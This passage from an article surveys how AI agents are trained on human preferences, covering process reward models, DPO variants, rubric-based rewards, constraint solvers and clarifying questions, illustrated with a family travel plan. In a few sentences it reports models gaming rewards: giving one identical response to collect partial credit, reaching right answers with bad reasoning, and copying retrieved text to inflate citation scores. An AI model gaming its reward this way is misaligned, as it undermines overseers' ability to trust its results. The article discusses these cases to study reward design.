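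Yu and colleagues are more concerned about variety. Preference training tends to concentrate a model on a few ways of solving a problem, which wastes effort when developers sample many attempts and keep the best. If the reference model produces one good solution four times as often as another equally good one, ideal DPO training preserves that ratio. The researchers add a term that rewards variety, which at one setting would reduce the ratio to two to one. Their 30-billion-parameter model came first among open-weight models on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of software repairs. Variety also matters in travel planning, because a family still deciding what it wants learns little from five versions of the same beach holiday.

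### The case for judging steps

Feedback on individual steps addresses credit assignment directly, because an annotator can mark the step that went wrong, whereas a single rating of a whole plan, such as a travel itinerary, doesn't identify the faulty step.

The best-known evidence for this view comes from mathematics. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a language model. The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI then trained a process reward model, which predicts the probability $p_t$ that each step is correct, and scored a solution by the probability that all its steps are correct:

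$$\text{score} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

If an output's score is the product of its step scores, four steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.81. If one step drops to 0.2, the output's score falls to 0.17, and the low step score shows where the problem is.

To test a reward model, the researchers generated many solutions to each problem and used the model to select one. The process reward model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers ran a smaller experiment in which the solutions were identical and the large process reward model replaced the human labellers. Feedback on steps again gave better results, whatever the amount of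 data.

Lightman and colleagues attribute the result to credit assignment. On a hard problem, most solutions contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling one more solution as wrong gives a reward model little information. They also see a safety benefit in feedback on steps, because a model rewarded only for its final answers can earn that reward with bad reasoning. Checking the steps of the family's agent would also expose side effects that don't appear in the itinerary.

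However, mathematics suits feedback on steps unusually well. A false line of algebra is false whatever comes next, and the labellers could consult the correct final answer. The late flight in the family's plan may be a mistake or a sensible saving, depending on what the agent does with the money. Labelling the steps was also tedious. In an early phase, labellers judged several alternatives at every step and spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Later, they stopped at the first mistake, which is harder to identify in a travel plan. Lightman and colleagues say they don't know how far their results extend beyond mathematics.

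A single verdict on a whole output is limited partly because it contains little information, and a more detailed verdict can help without any feedback on steps. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on TravelPlanner, a benchmark whose itineraries must satisfy common sense and the traveller's stated requirements. Some runs rewarded the agent only if the finished plan met every constraint. Others also gave partial credit for the share of constraints met. With an 8-billion-parameter model, all five pass-or-fail runs collapsed and produced no valid plans, while the runs with partial credit reached an average pass rate of 39.9%.

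The likely reason is that GRPO learns from differences in score within a group of attempts. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model never produced a passing plan, so under pass-or-fail scoring every attempt got zero and there was nothing to learn from. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model passed 0.6% of the time, so about one in twenty groups of eight attempts would contain a success. That was apparently enough, because after training the larger model passed 44.3% of the time with pass-or-fail rewards and 42.3% with partial credit.

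Zhu and colleagues call partial credit a process-level signal, but the agent receives it once, after finishing the plan. Their experiment therefore supports more detailed feedback but doesn't show that feedback must arrive step by step. Models can also exploit partial credit. In early experiments for *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), a model collected points for TravelPlanner's easy constraints by giving the same response to every request.

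### From mathematics to agents

Process reward models spread first to other tasks in which the model works alone, such as writing code or answering questions about tables. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) describes more recent ones for web navigation and software engineering, and introduces one for data analysis. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists others for finance and for agents that operate graphical interfaces. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses planning problems to generate step-level training data.

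Labelling steps by hand is expensive, so developers of agents often estimate the value of a step by running the agent from that point several times. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* with an agent that has to put a clean apple in the fridge in a simulated kitchen. After the agent has washed the apple, they run it three times from that point. It puts the apple away in two of the runs and fails in the third because it doesn't open the fridge, so washing the apple gets a value of two thirds.

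This changes what a step label means. In OpenAI's mathematics data, a label recorded a person's opinion that a line was correct and useful. The two thirds in the apple example instead estimates the chance of eventual success, and someone or something still has to decide which endings count as successes. That decision is easy when the goal is an apple in a fridge, but not when the task is to plan a holiday.

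The estimates are also noisy. With five continuations, a step whose true chance of success is 50% gets an estimate with a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so an agent could easily learn to prefer the worse of two similar steps.

### Step scores and penalties in a travel planner

Zhou, Hong and colleagues, in *Constrained Human Preference Alignment for Natural Language Planning with LLMs*, a two-page paper from a 2025 conference, apply step scores directly to plans. A language model first writes a set of candidate plans. A process reward model, which the researchers trained with DPO, then scores each step of a plan $x$, such as one day of a trip, and adds up the scores:

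$$R(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{D} r_t(x).$$

The sum ignores how the days affect one another, which is exactly what worries the supporters of whole-output feedback. The researchers do account for broken constraints separately, by subtracting three penalties:

$$f(x) = R(x) - \gamma_1\, g_{\text{env}}(x) - \gamma_2\, g_{\text{com}}(x) - \gamma_3\, g_{\text{hard}}(x).$$

The first penalty covers plans that the environment doesn't allow, such as a flight that doesn't exist. The second covers breaches of common sense, such as two lunches on the same day, and the third covers the user's hard constraints. Suppose the five days of the family's trip score 4, 3, 5, 2 and 4, for a total of 18, and the plan is over budget. If the budget penalty is 6, the plan scores 12 and loses to a duller one that scores 14 and breaks no rules. If the penalty is 3, the over-budget plan scores 15 and wins, so a penalty enforces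 a hard constraint only if it is large enough.

The system then splits each plan into fragments and flags those that have low scores or break a constraint. A language model suggests changes to the flagged fragments and rewrites them. It can also combine good fragments from two plans. The system adds the new plans to the candidates, then evaluates and rewrites again until it reaches its limit on evaluations. Step scores are useful here because the system can use them to find which day to rewrite, which it couldn't do with only a low score for the whole trip.

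On TravelPlanner, Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 84.31%, against 80.52% for the best comparison method, which repeatedly revises a plan. The margins were larger on two tasks from Natural Plan, another planning benchmark, at 87.11% against 74.77% for trips and 80.74% against 67.76% for meetings. The researchers didn't test the same loop with one score for the whole plan, so the gains may come from the penalties or the rewriting.

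The paper also reports better "human preference alignment", but the plans were scored by three reward models, with no human raters. The new method scored about 1.6 to 2.5 points higher than the best alternative on each. The paper does not identify who supplied the preferences behind its own process reward model. The results show that the system can find plans that reward models score highly, but not whether a family would choose them.

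A travel planner in commercial use offers better evidence about steps. *DeepTravel* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for the business-travel app of DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. During training, a language model first checks whether the whole itinerary is feasible and meets the user's requirements. If it does, the model goes back through the agent's turns and checks that the itinerary agrees with what each tool returned. The agent gets a reward of 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise.

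The researchers removed one check at a time when training an 8-billion-parameter version. The share of itineraries that human evaluators passed fell from 70% to 58% without the turn-by-turn check and to 66% without the whole-itinerary check. The gap between the two effects was wider on hard requests with no personal constraints, where an automated judge's pass rate fell from 20.2% to 5.3% without the turn-by-turn check and to 18.2% without the whole-itinerary check.

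Checking steps helped a great deal, but these checks were about facts. They can show that an agent invented a train or contradicted its own search results, but not whether the traveller would have wanted an earlier train. In three months of live use, human annotators gave the full-size system its lowest mark, 76.6%, for meeting personalised requirements, compared with 98.0% for completeness. Ning and colleagues report a higher overall pass rate, 82.6%, than that lowest mark, which is odd if a plan has to pass on all seven of their criteria. Perhaps the annotators didn't apply the personal criterion to every request.

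### Comparing groups of actions

Gao and colleagues propose Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL) as a compromise. They argue that a whole trajectory is too coarse a unit and a single step too noisy, so they add comparisons between short runs of actions that belong together. For the family's agent, one such group might be searching for apartments, checking for a lift and measuring the walk to the station. Each action is of little use until the agent combines it with the others to work out where the grandparent can stay.

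The method begins with successful trajectories from GPT-4o, which a smaller model learns to imitate. The smaller model then produces worse alternatives at three levels. For trajectory-level DPO, it attempts the whole task again. For step-level DPO, it takes over from GPT-4o at some point and carries on to the end, and the comparison is between the two continuations. For group-level DPO, it writes a sequence of actions as long as GPT-4o's group, starting from the same context $c$. If $G_w$ is GPT-4o's group and $G_l$ the alternative, the loss has the familiar form:

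$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(G_w \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G_w \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(G_l \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(G_l \mid c)}\right).$$

Training minimises the sum of the three losses and an imitation loss. It starts with short groups in which GPT-4o's version is clearly better, then gradually adds longer ones in which the two versions are closer in quality.

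Gao and colleagues tested HPL on household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and database queries (InterCode-SQL). The table gives success rates in per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model. The last column averages all six scores in the paper, including those the table omits.

| Training | Chores in new rooms | Shopping | Database queries | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
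| Imitation only | 73.6 | 31.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| Whole trajectories | 77.9 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Single steps | 78.1 | 33.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| HPL | 84.1 | 35.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 |

Comparing whole trajectories worked about as well as comparing steps, with a difference smaller than the variation between runs. But for a smaller model on the household tasks, the trajectory comparisons took about 30,000 calls to a language model and the step comparisons about 750,000. HPL's groups alone took roughly 200,000. On this evidence, a developer choosing between the two older methods would have little reason to compare steps.

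HPL did better than either, mostly on the chores. In shopping, the task closest to the family's, its lead over step comparisons was three of the 200 test purchases. When the researchers removed parts of the method, dropping the group-level loss hurt performance more than dropping either of the other losses. Presenting all the groups at once instead of gradually cut the average from 67.8 to 65.3 in that set of runs. The boundaries between groups mattered less. The version in the table used GPT-4o to divide the trajectories into meaningful subtasks, but cutting them into blocks of three actions still gave an average of 66.3.

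The paper also includes a theorem that groups of a suitable length reduce the variance of the loss while adding at most a small error $\epsilon$, but that length is impractical. It depends on a discount factor $\gamma$, which sets how quickly later rewards lose importance. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a maximum reward of 1, the paper's $\beta$ of 0.3 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives groups of 39 actions, but ALFWorld stops the agent after 30. The paper says that $\gamma$ is close to 1 in its tasks, which makes the required groups even longer, so the case for groups rests on the experiments.

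In those experiments, GPT-4o's trajectories were preferred because the environment gave them a higher reward, not because anyone judged them better. WebShop calculates that reward with a formula that compares the purchase with the requested attributes, options and price. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may inherit GPT-4o's biases. HPL is a promising way to distribute credit across a task once a reliable measure of success exists, but it doesn't provide that measure for tasks such as planning a holiday.

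### Matching steps across trajectories of different length

HPL can compare groups because both versions start from the same point. Two agents that plan the family's trip independently soon diverge. One might finish in twenty steps and the other in sixty, and step twelve might be a hotel search in one trajectory and a currency conversion in the other.

Truong and colleagues address this with multi-level preference learning, which looks for the closest match to each step of the better trajectory among the steps of the worse one. Two steps get a point if the agent takes the same action, another if it uses the same tool, and up to one more for overlap between the words in its memory at the time. The matches have to keep their order, so a later step in one trajectory can't match an earlier point in the other than the step before it did. The agent's first hotel search would typically match the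 other agent's first hotel search, even if they happened at steps four and twelve. For each matched pair $(i,j)$, the model computes

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_i^+ \mid h_i^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i^+ \mid h_i^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_j^- \mid h_j^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_j^- \mid h_j^-)}\right),$$

and the loss is the average of $-\log p_{ij}$ over the pairs. The researchers add this to trajectory-level DPO. They also give less weight to pairs the model already gets right, so that common, easy decisions don't dominate training.

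In their tests, a model trained with trajectory-level DPO alone correctly answered 61.6% of the questions on Bamboogle, which requires combining facts from several searches, and 21.3% on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Adding the matched steps raised these scores to 76.0% and 36.2%, and the extra weight on hard pairs raised them to 81.6% and 41.7%. These gains are much larger than HPL's, and were on tasks with definite answers that GPT-4o could mark as right or wrong.

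The matching adds no new judgment about the steps, though. If the family prefers the first itinerary, the method treats each of its matched steps as better than its partner, including a hotel search that was actually worse. The method also adds its own preference for shorter attempts, slightly lowering their scores for extra tool calls and steps when it picks the best and worst of four. This penalty makes sense for trivia questions, but it could teach a travel agent to skip the search that would have revealed the stairs.

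Other researchers now adjust the balance between whole and step at each decision. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the balance by how improbable the response was under the model that produced it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, set it by how much of the variation in results comes from the step itself. Their method relies on the step's estimate if attempts that make the same choice tend to end the same way, and relies more on the result of the whole trajectory if the endings depend mostly on what happens later. Both methods improved on earlier ones in ALFWorld and WebShop, where the environment supplies the final score.

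## The view that preferences should be written down as criteria

No simulator can score a family holiday the way a simulated shop can score what an agent bought. Some researchers therefore propose listing what a good output needs and scoring each attempt against the list. Such a list is called a rubric, a term borrowed from teachers, who mark essays this way. Each criterion has a weight, and an automated judge, usually a language model, decides which criteria the output meets.

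Written criteria suit long outputs because these can be good in some respects and bad in others. A research report may cite its sources carefully and still ignore half the question. If a person prefers it to another report, the choice doesn't show which quality they based it on. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on such choices tend to pick up superficial features, such as an answer's length or formatting, and need many comparisons. By contrast, a judge that only checks whether every hotel in a travel plan has step-free access won't score the plan higher for being longer.

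People can also read a rubric and correct it. An adult who notices that the rubric omits the toddler's nap can add it, which nobody can do with a reward model's parameters. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ARCANE that draws up a rubric through dialogue with the people concerned and updates it without retraining when their preferences change. Rubrics also help developers. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite search queries and kept a separate score for each criterion so that they could trace a low reward to its cause.

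### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues give each prompt $x$ its own rubric of $k$ criteria. Criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$ and a check $c_j$, which returns 1 if the answer $y$ meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}.$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. A rubric for the family's trip might look like this:

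| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Every place they stay has step-free access | 5 | Yes |
| The total cost is at most 3,000 euros | 4 | No |
| No day has more than two outings | 2 | Yes |
| The hotel is on a quiet street | 1 | Yes |

The plan scores $(5+2+1)/12 = 8/12$, or about 0.67, although the family can't afford it. With these weights, it still ranks below any affordable, accessible plan, because even one that fails the last two criteria scores 9/12, or 0.75. But if the family adds two more wishes with a weight of 2 each, an over-budget plan that grants every wish scores 12/16, or 0.75, while an affordable plan that grants none of them scores 9/16, or 0.56. To work as a hard constraint, a criterion must outweigh all the soft preferences combined.

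A task with a checkable answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, given a weight of 1. In mathematics, the criterion is that the answer matches the known solution, and in programming, it is that the code passes the tests. Gunjal and colleagues therefore present rubrics as an extension of the training that has worked well in those two fields. The formula does extend to open-ended tasks, but the checks may be less reliable there because a language model has to judge criteria such as "the itinerary leaves the toddler enough rest".

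The paper calls the formula above explicit aggregation, in which a judge checks each criterion separately and the weights combine the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, with each criterion labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. This method avoids the need to choose numerical weights, but it doesn't show how the judge combined the criteria.

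The researchers assembled about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science. Language models wrote the rubric for each question from a reference answer. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but starting with about 150 is safer. The rubric awards five points for using the formula, five for recommending the safe dose and four for explaining why the first dose is only partial. Other details earn fewer points.

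Gunjal and colleagues then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. As a baseline, they trained the same model on the judge's overall rating of each answer, without a rubric. Implicit aggregation beat the baseline by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

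HealthBench grades answers against written criteria, which favours a model trained on written criteria. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which doesn't grade this way. A further experiment on HealthBench helps show what the rubrics contributed. Training on a judge's bare rating gave a score of 23.9%. Letting the judge see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and rubrics written without a reference answer did about as well, at 32.0%. Rubrics written from reference answers reached 35.9%. A holiday plan has no reference answer, so the 32.0% is the fairer guide, and it is still about eight points above the score from the bare rating.

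In another set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Implicit aggregation also did better overall than the explicit weighted sum. On this evidence, a long list of criteria helps more than a careful ranking of them, but medical answers rarely involve anything like the family's budget, where the ranking matters most.

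Gunjal and colleagues didn't test agents, but later work has. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), a language model writes a rubric from the task description and the list of available tools, without seeing any attempt at the task. The criteria cover whether the agent completed the task, chose suitable tools, gave them the right inputs and based its claims on what the tools returned. Small judges using these rubrics provided a steadier training signal than large ones that gave a general verdict. *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) scores each step of a trajectory on criteria written for the task. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.79, and DPO on the resulting pairs raised task success by 6.8% to 8.5% over the best alternative. These criteria mostly measure competence, which is easier to specify than a family's tastes.

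### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write good rubrics, but it takes them a lot of work. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, an average of nearly ten per conversation.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment firm Vanguard tried to get more from a smaller amount of expert work. Experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries as 0, 1 or 2 and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into a rubric of four weighted criteria, such as whether the new query kept the original intent. Before training, they checked the rubric's scores against held-back expert labels. A language model then applied the rubric to every new query.

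Their paper also calculates how often pass-or-fail rewards leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, as apparently happened to the small travel planner in *Planner-R1*. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all eight attempts in a group fail with probability $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. In the experiment, rewards differed within 44% of groups under graded scoring and 6.5% under pass-or-fail scoring, and the ranking of search results improved by up to 6.7%. However, the reward mixed the expert rubric with an automatic measure of search quality, so it's unclear how much the experts' judgment contributed. The tests also used general-knowledge questions, although the argument for needing experts came from finance.

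Language models write criteria at almost no cost, but even a model that writes them as well as a person can use only the information it has. Its rubric will usually omit any preference that the request leaves out. For the family's trip, it would probably include rest for the toddler, but not the grandparent's dislike of buses unless someone had mentioned it.

### Learning to write rubrics from comparisons

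People find it easier to choose between two reports than to list what makes a report good. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses such choices to train a model that writes rubrics. Experts make these choices once, and the model can then write a rubric for any new question.

The researchers generated questions from a graph of linked topics in fields such as law, business, science and health. AI agents wrote several reports on each question, and the researchers kept the two best, because the rubric generator would have learned little from an obviously weak report. At least three of sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, voted on each of the 5,651 pairs, and the majority determined which report was preferred.

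The generator reads a question and writes a weighted rubric. A separate language model rates both reports on every criterion, and the weighted average of the ratings is the report's score. The generator's reward has three parts:

$$R = a\,R_{\text{choice}} + b\,R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{format}}.$$

$R_{\text{choice}}$, the only term that depends on the experts' choices, is $+1$ if the report they preferred gets the higher score and $-1$ otherwise. $R_{\text{quality}}$ is a language model's rating of the rubric's coherence, coverage and relevance. $R_{\text{format}}$ is $-1$ if a program can't read the rubric's format and 0 if it can. The constants $a$ and $b$ are weights.

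The table shows how often each kind of rubric matched the experts' choice on pairs held back from training. It also gives scores on DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of 100 research questions, for agents trained with each kind of rubric.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement with experts | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| People, one general rubric for all questions | 48.8% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5, on request | 60.8% | 43.4 |
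| Generator trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% | 43.4 |
| Generator trained with the three-part reward | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The general rubric did no better than chance. GPT-5's rubrics did better, but GPT-5 already picked the experts' choice 60.3% of the time when it rated each report without a rubric. Writing the criteria down therefore added almost nothing by itself, and the improvement came from the experts' comparisons. A generator trained with $R_{\text{choice}}$ but without $R_{\text{quality}}$ reached 64.8%. The full reward added another 0.9 points, which could easily be chance, because the test set has only about 565 pairs and each percentage has a standard error of about two points.

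There is more room to improve on 65.7% than Lv and colleagues suggest. They argue that it is close to the practical maximum because two experts agreed on a pair only 71.4% of the time. But if each expert independently picks the better report with probability $p$, two experts agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so 71.4% agreement corresponds to a $p$ of about 83%. *TripScore* applies a similar correction to judgments of travel plans, where experts agreed 71.7% of the time, and puts the human ceiling at about 84%.

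On DeepResearch Bench, an agent built on the open model Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 41.8 before this training. Training with GPT-5's rubrics added 1.6 points and training with the learned rubrics added 7.5, which brought the agent close to Google's Gemini Deep Research at 49.7. A five-point advantage in predicting experts' choices came with a much larger advantage in training. But language models graded these reports, for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction following and readability. The generator learned from 16 experts, but none of them judged whether its rubrics led to better reports.

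*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which trains a similar generator, notes that telling two answers apart is a different goal from being faithful to the task. If the preferred itineraries often included a map, a rubric that asked for a map would predict people's choices well, even if the map wasn't the reason for those choices. Lv and colleagues measured how useful their rubrics were for scoring and training, but did not audit every criterion. Auditing matters if people are supposed to read and correct the rubric, because they need it to list the actual reasons for their choices.

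Written criteria can also apply to single steps. *Co-ReAct* (2026) trains a generator to write criteria for an agent's next action. The generator's reward is higher when ranking by those criteria gives a result closer to an expert ranking.

### Rubrics that change during training

A rubric written before the research starts can't include what the research will find. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding criteria during training. Before training, GPT-4.1 searches the web for each question and uses the results to write a first set of criteria, which stay in use throughout. At every training step, the research agent writes several reports on the same question, and GPT-4.1 reads them with their search records and proposes new criteria. Some reward a strength, such as a relevant finding that appears in only one report. Others penalise a bad habit, such as copying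 retrieved text word for word to score well on citation accuracy.

The list would soon become too long to use, so the system prunes the added criteria. It removes any on which all current reports score the same, then keeps those with the widest spread of scores, up to a limit. If every draft of the family's trip had a place for the toddler to nap, the system would remove an added criterion about naps, because it could no longer help GRPO distinguish between drafts, but would keep a criterion that half of the drafts met.

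The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, DR Tulu-8B, averaged 65.6 on four benchmarks of long research answers, up from 53.9 before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research scored 64.9 and cost about $1.80 per question, compared with a fifth of a cent for DR Tulu-8B. The method doesn't seem to need a strong judge. When the small model Qwen3-8B both wrote and applied the criteria, the average after 1,000 training steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 when GPT models did both.

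The changing rubrics account for only a small part of the improvement. Without them, performance was up to two points lower, although the gap grew as training went on. Basing the criteria on web search results also helped. In shorter runs, the average rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with general criteria, 55.6 with criteria that a model wrote from memory, and 56.7 with criteria based on search results.

DR Tulu's rubrics lose one of the original advantages of written criteria, which is that people can read and correct them. Nobody could do that for criteria that change at every step for thousands of questions. A language model also generates the criteria from the differences it identifies between reports, without input from the person who asked the question. That may be acceptable for a question about a genetic disease, where most readers want the same evidence, but it is less so for planning a holiday.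 All four benchmarks grade answers against rubrics that people wrote or checked, so the results show that the model meets such criteria but not whether readers prefer its reports.

Lv and colleagues list DR Tulu-8B at 43.4 on DeepResearch Bench and their own agent at 49.3. But their agent uses a 30-billion-parameter model and a different workflow, so the comparison is weak evidence of which kind of rubric is better.

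### Handing the constraints to a solver

In all of these methods, an output can make up for failing one criterion by meeting others. *TripScore* limits this by checking the basics first. A plan in the wrong format or with invented details gets $-3$. A plan that passes this check but breaks common sense, for example by visiting a museum when it is closed, gets 0. Only a plan that passes both checks earns credit for soft criteria such as pacing and a sensible grouping of sights. *TripScore* sets its weights to match comparisons by 203 travel experts, and its score agrees with the experts on about 61% of pairs.

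These first checks don't cover the traveller's own limits. For real requests, a language model rates from 1 to 5 how well the plan meets the user's wishes, and this rating goes into the weighted part of the score. The family's 3,000-euro limit would therefore be traded off against the other things in that part.

The strictest version of the view takes hard constraints out of the scoring. A language model translates the request into constraints, and a conventional program called a solver looks for a plan that satisfies all of them. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to the TravelPlanner benchmark. *TripScore* puts the method's pass rate at 97%, compared with 4.4% for the best language models when the benchmark came out.

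*Personal Travel Solver* (Shao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds preferences that the user never states. The system first turns the request into fields such as dates, budget, cuisine and room type. A language model then reads up to 25 of the user's Google reviews and lists what the user liked and disliked, leaving out passing circumstances such as the weather. The system keeps the top five likes and the top five dislikes. A recommender model then selects the 50 places to visit that best fit this profile.

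The solver gives each flight, hotel, restaurant and attraction a variable that equals 1 if the plan includes it and 0 if it doesn't. Constraints are equations and inequalities over these variables. For a trip of $d$ days with a budget of $B$, they include

$$C_{\text{flight}} + C_{\text{hotel}} + C_{\text{dining}} \le B, \qquad \sum_i r_i = 3d, \qquad 2d \le \sum_j a_j \le 3d,$$

where the $C$ terms are costs, $r_i$ stands for restaurants and $a_j$ for attractions. The plan must stay within budget, with three meals and two or three attractions a day.

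The inferred preferences are soft. An attraction earns 10 points for each feature the user likes and 20 for each disliked feature it lacks, because the researchers assume that bad experiences matter more than good ones. Suppose a user likes historical sites and free entry, and dislikes poor parking and places without a café. A free historical site with good parking but no café scores $10 + 10 + 20 = 40$. The solver looks for the plan that minimizes total cost minus total points.

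On 1,000 test requests, the system met every constraint 96.6% of the time, while GPT-4o did so 0.4% of the time when it wrote the plans directly. The evidence on preferences is weaker. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared plans against a profile drawn from the same reviews and favoured those from the version that used the reviews. No travellers judged the plans, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. The researchers also chose the 1,155 people with the most reviews, and most travellers leave far less evidence of their tastes.

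A solver of this kind can find a plan that meets all the constraints or prove that none exists. A language model alone can't guarantee either. But the solver's guarantee covers only the constraints that someone wrote. In the paper's own example, the traveller has breakfast and lunch in Atlanta on the first day, before landing there at 14:28. The constraints require three meals a day but don't specify when the plane arrives. Such gaps can be fixed. *LLMAP* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives its route solver opening hours, the user's time limits and the order in which tasks have to happen.

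The formula the solver minimises also contains preferences that no user expressed. Since it subtracts points from dollars, a liked feature is worth ten dollars and avoiding a disliked one is worth twenty. Attractions cost nothing in the model and almost always earn points, so the solver will tend to schedule the maximum of three a day, as the Atlanta plan does. Hotels earn no points, so it picks the cheapest one that satisfies the constraints. A family with a toddler and a grandparent would probably want fewer outings and a better hotel, but the request format has no field for pace or step-free access.

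Translating requests into symbolic form is another weak point. *To the Globe (TTG)* (Ju and Jiang, 2024) reports that its language model produced exactly the right symbolic form for about 91% of requests. When the translation is wrong, the solver returns an optimal plan for something the user didn't ask for. The accuracy would probably be lower on requests written by people, because the test requests were machine-written versions of symbolic forms. The requests in *Personal Travel Solver* also began as lists of fields, which a language model then put into words.

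Real requests are much harder than synthetic ones to translate into the variables and limits that a solver needs. *TripScore* includes 219 requests that people typed into a travel app, some for themed trips such as a Harry Potter trail. In preliminary tests, two solver-based systems produced a valid plan for only about 1% of these. On the synthetic requests, the same two systems managed 37% and 58% with GPT-4o. The researchers say they put little effort into adapting the systems to real requests, so better prompts or newer models might do much better.

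Some wishes are also hard to write down as criteria. The adult could set a limit of two outings a day, but might not know whether two is too many until they see the specific outings. If no direct flight fits the budget, the solver can prove it, but someone still has to ask the family for a second choice.

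## The view that the assistant should draw preferences out as it works

Rubrics and comparisons of finished plans don't reliably capture preferences that a family hasn't mentioned or hasn't formed yet. Some researchers conclude that developers should train the assistant to collaborate by asking useful questions, showing options and acting on the family's reactions.

Ordinary preference training tends to discourage this, because a rater who sees only the next message may prefer an immediate answer.

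### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant can plan a slow trip or a busy one, and thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the slow one suits the family. The right trip is worth 10 to them and the wrong one 4. If the assistant acts now, it should plan the slow trip, which is worth on average

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 = 7.6.$$

If it asks first and gets a true answer, it will plan the right trip, worth 10. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the burden on the family is less than 2.4. That burden includes reading the question, thinking about it, replying, and any delay. An agent that sends a question at two in the morning may have to wait hours for a reply.

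*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general version of this calculation. In simplified form, the net value of a question $q$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\big[V(b_y)\big] - V(b) - C(q),$$

where $b$ is what the assistant believes now, $b_y$ is what it would believe after the answer $y$, $V$ is the value of the best plan given those beliefs, and $C(q)$ is the cost of asking. An assistant that was already 95% sure about the slow trip would gain only 0.3 from the answer. If the wrong trip were worth 9 instead of 4, it would gain 0.4. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh questions this way in four settings, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. The agents did at least as well as those using the best hand-tuned rules, and up to 1.36 utility points better when questions were costly.

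Questions are worth less when the preference is still forming. If the adult has only a vague idea of the right pace and answers correctly 80% of the time, the trip is worth $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8$, and the value of asking falls from 2.4 to 1.2. If the adult answers correctly only 60% of the time, the value of asking falls to zero, because the assistant could already guess correctly that often.

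### Rewarding a question for what it leads to

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask useful questions without explicitly calculating each question's value. It scores each reply by simulating what would happen next.

Say a user asks for help with a blog post, and the model could either write a full draft or ask about the tone. GPT-4o mini plays the user and can see a finished article that represents what the user wants. For each possible reply, the model and the simulated user continue the conversation for up to two more turns, and they do this three times. Each simulated conversation gets a score:

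$$R = S - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens},\, 1) + E.$$

$S$ measures success, which for a document is its similarity to the hidden article. The middle term penalises long conversations, and $E$ is a language model's rating of how engaging the assistant was. The original reply's reward is the average of the three scores. A question that leads to a better article therefore earns a reward immediately, although it adds nothing to the article. Gao and colleagues assigned a value to washing an apple in much the same way, but here the simulation includes a user.

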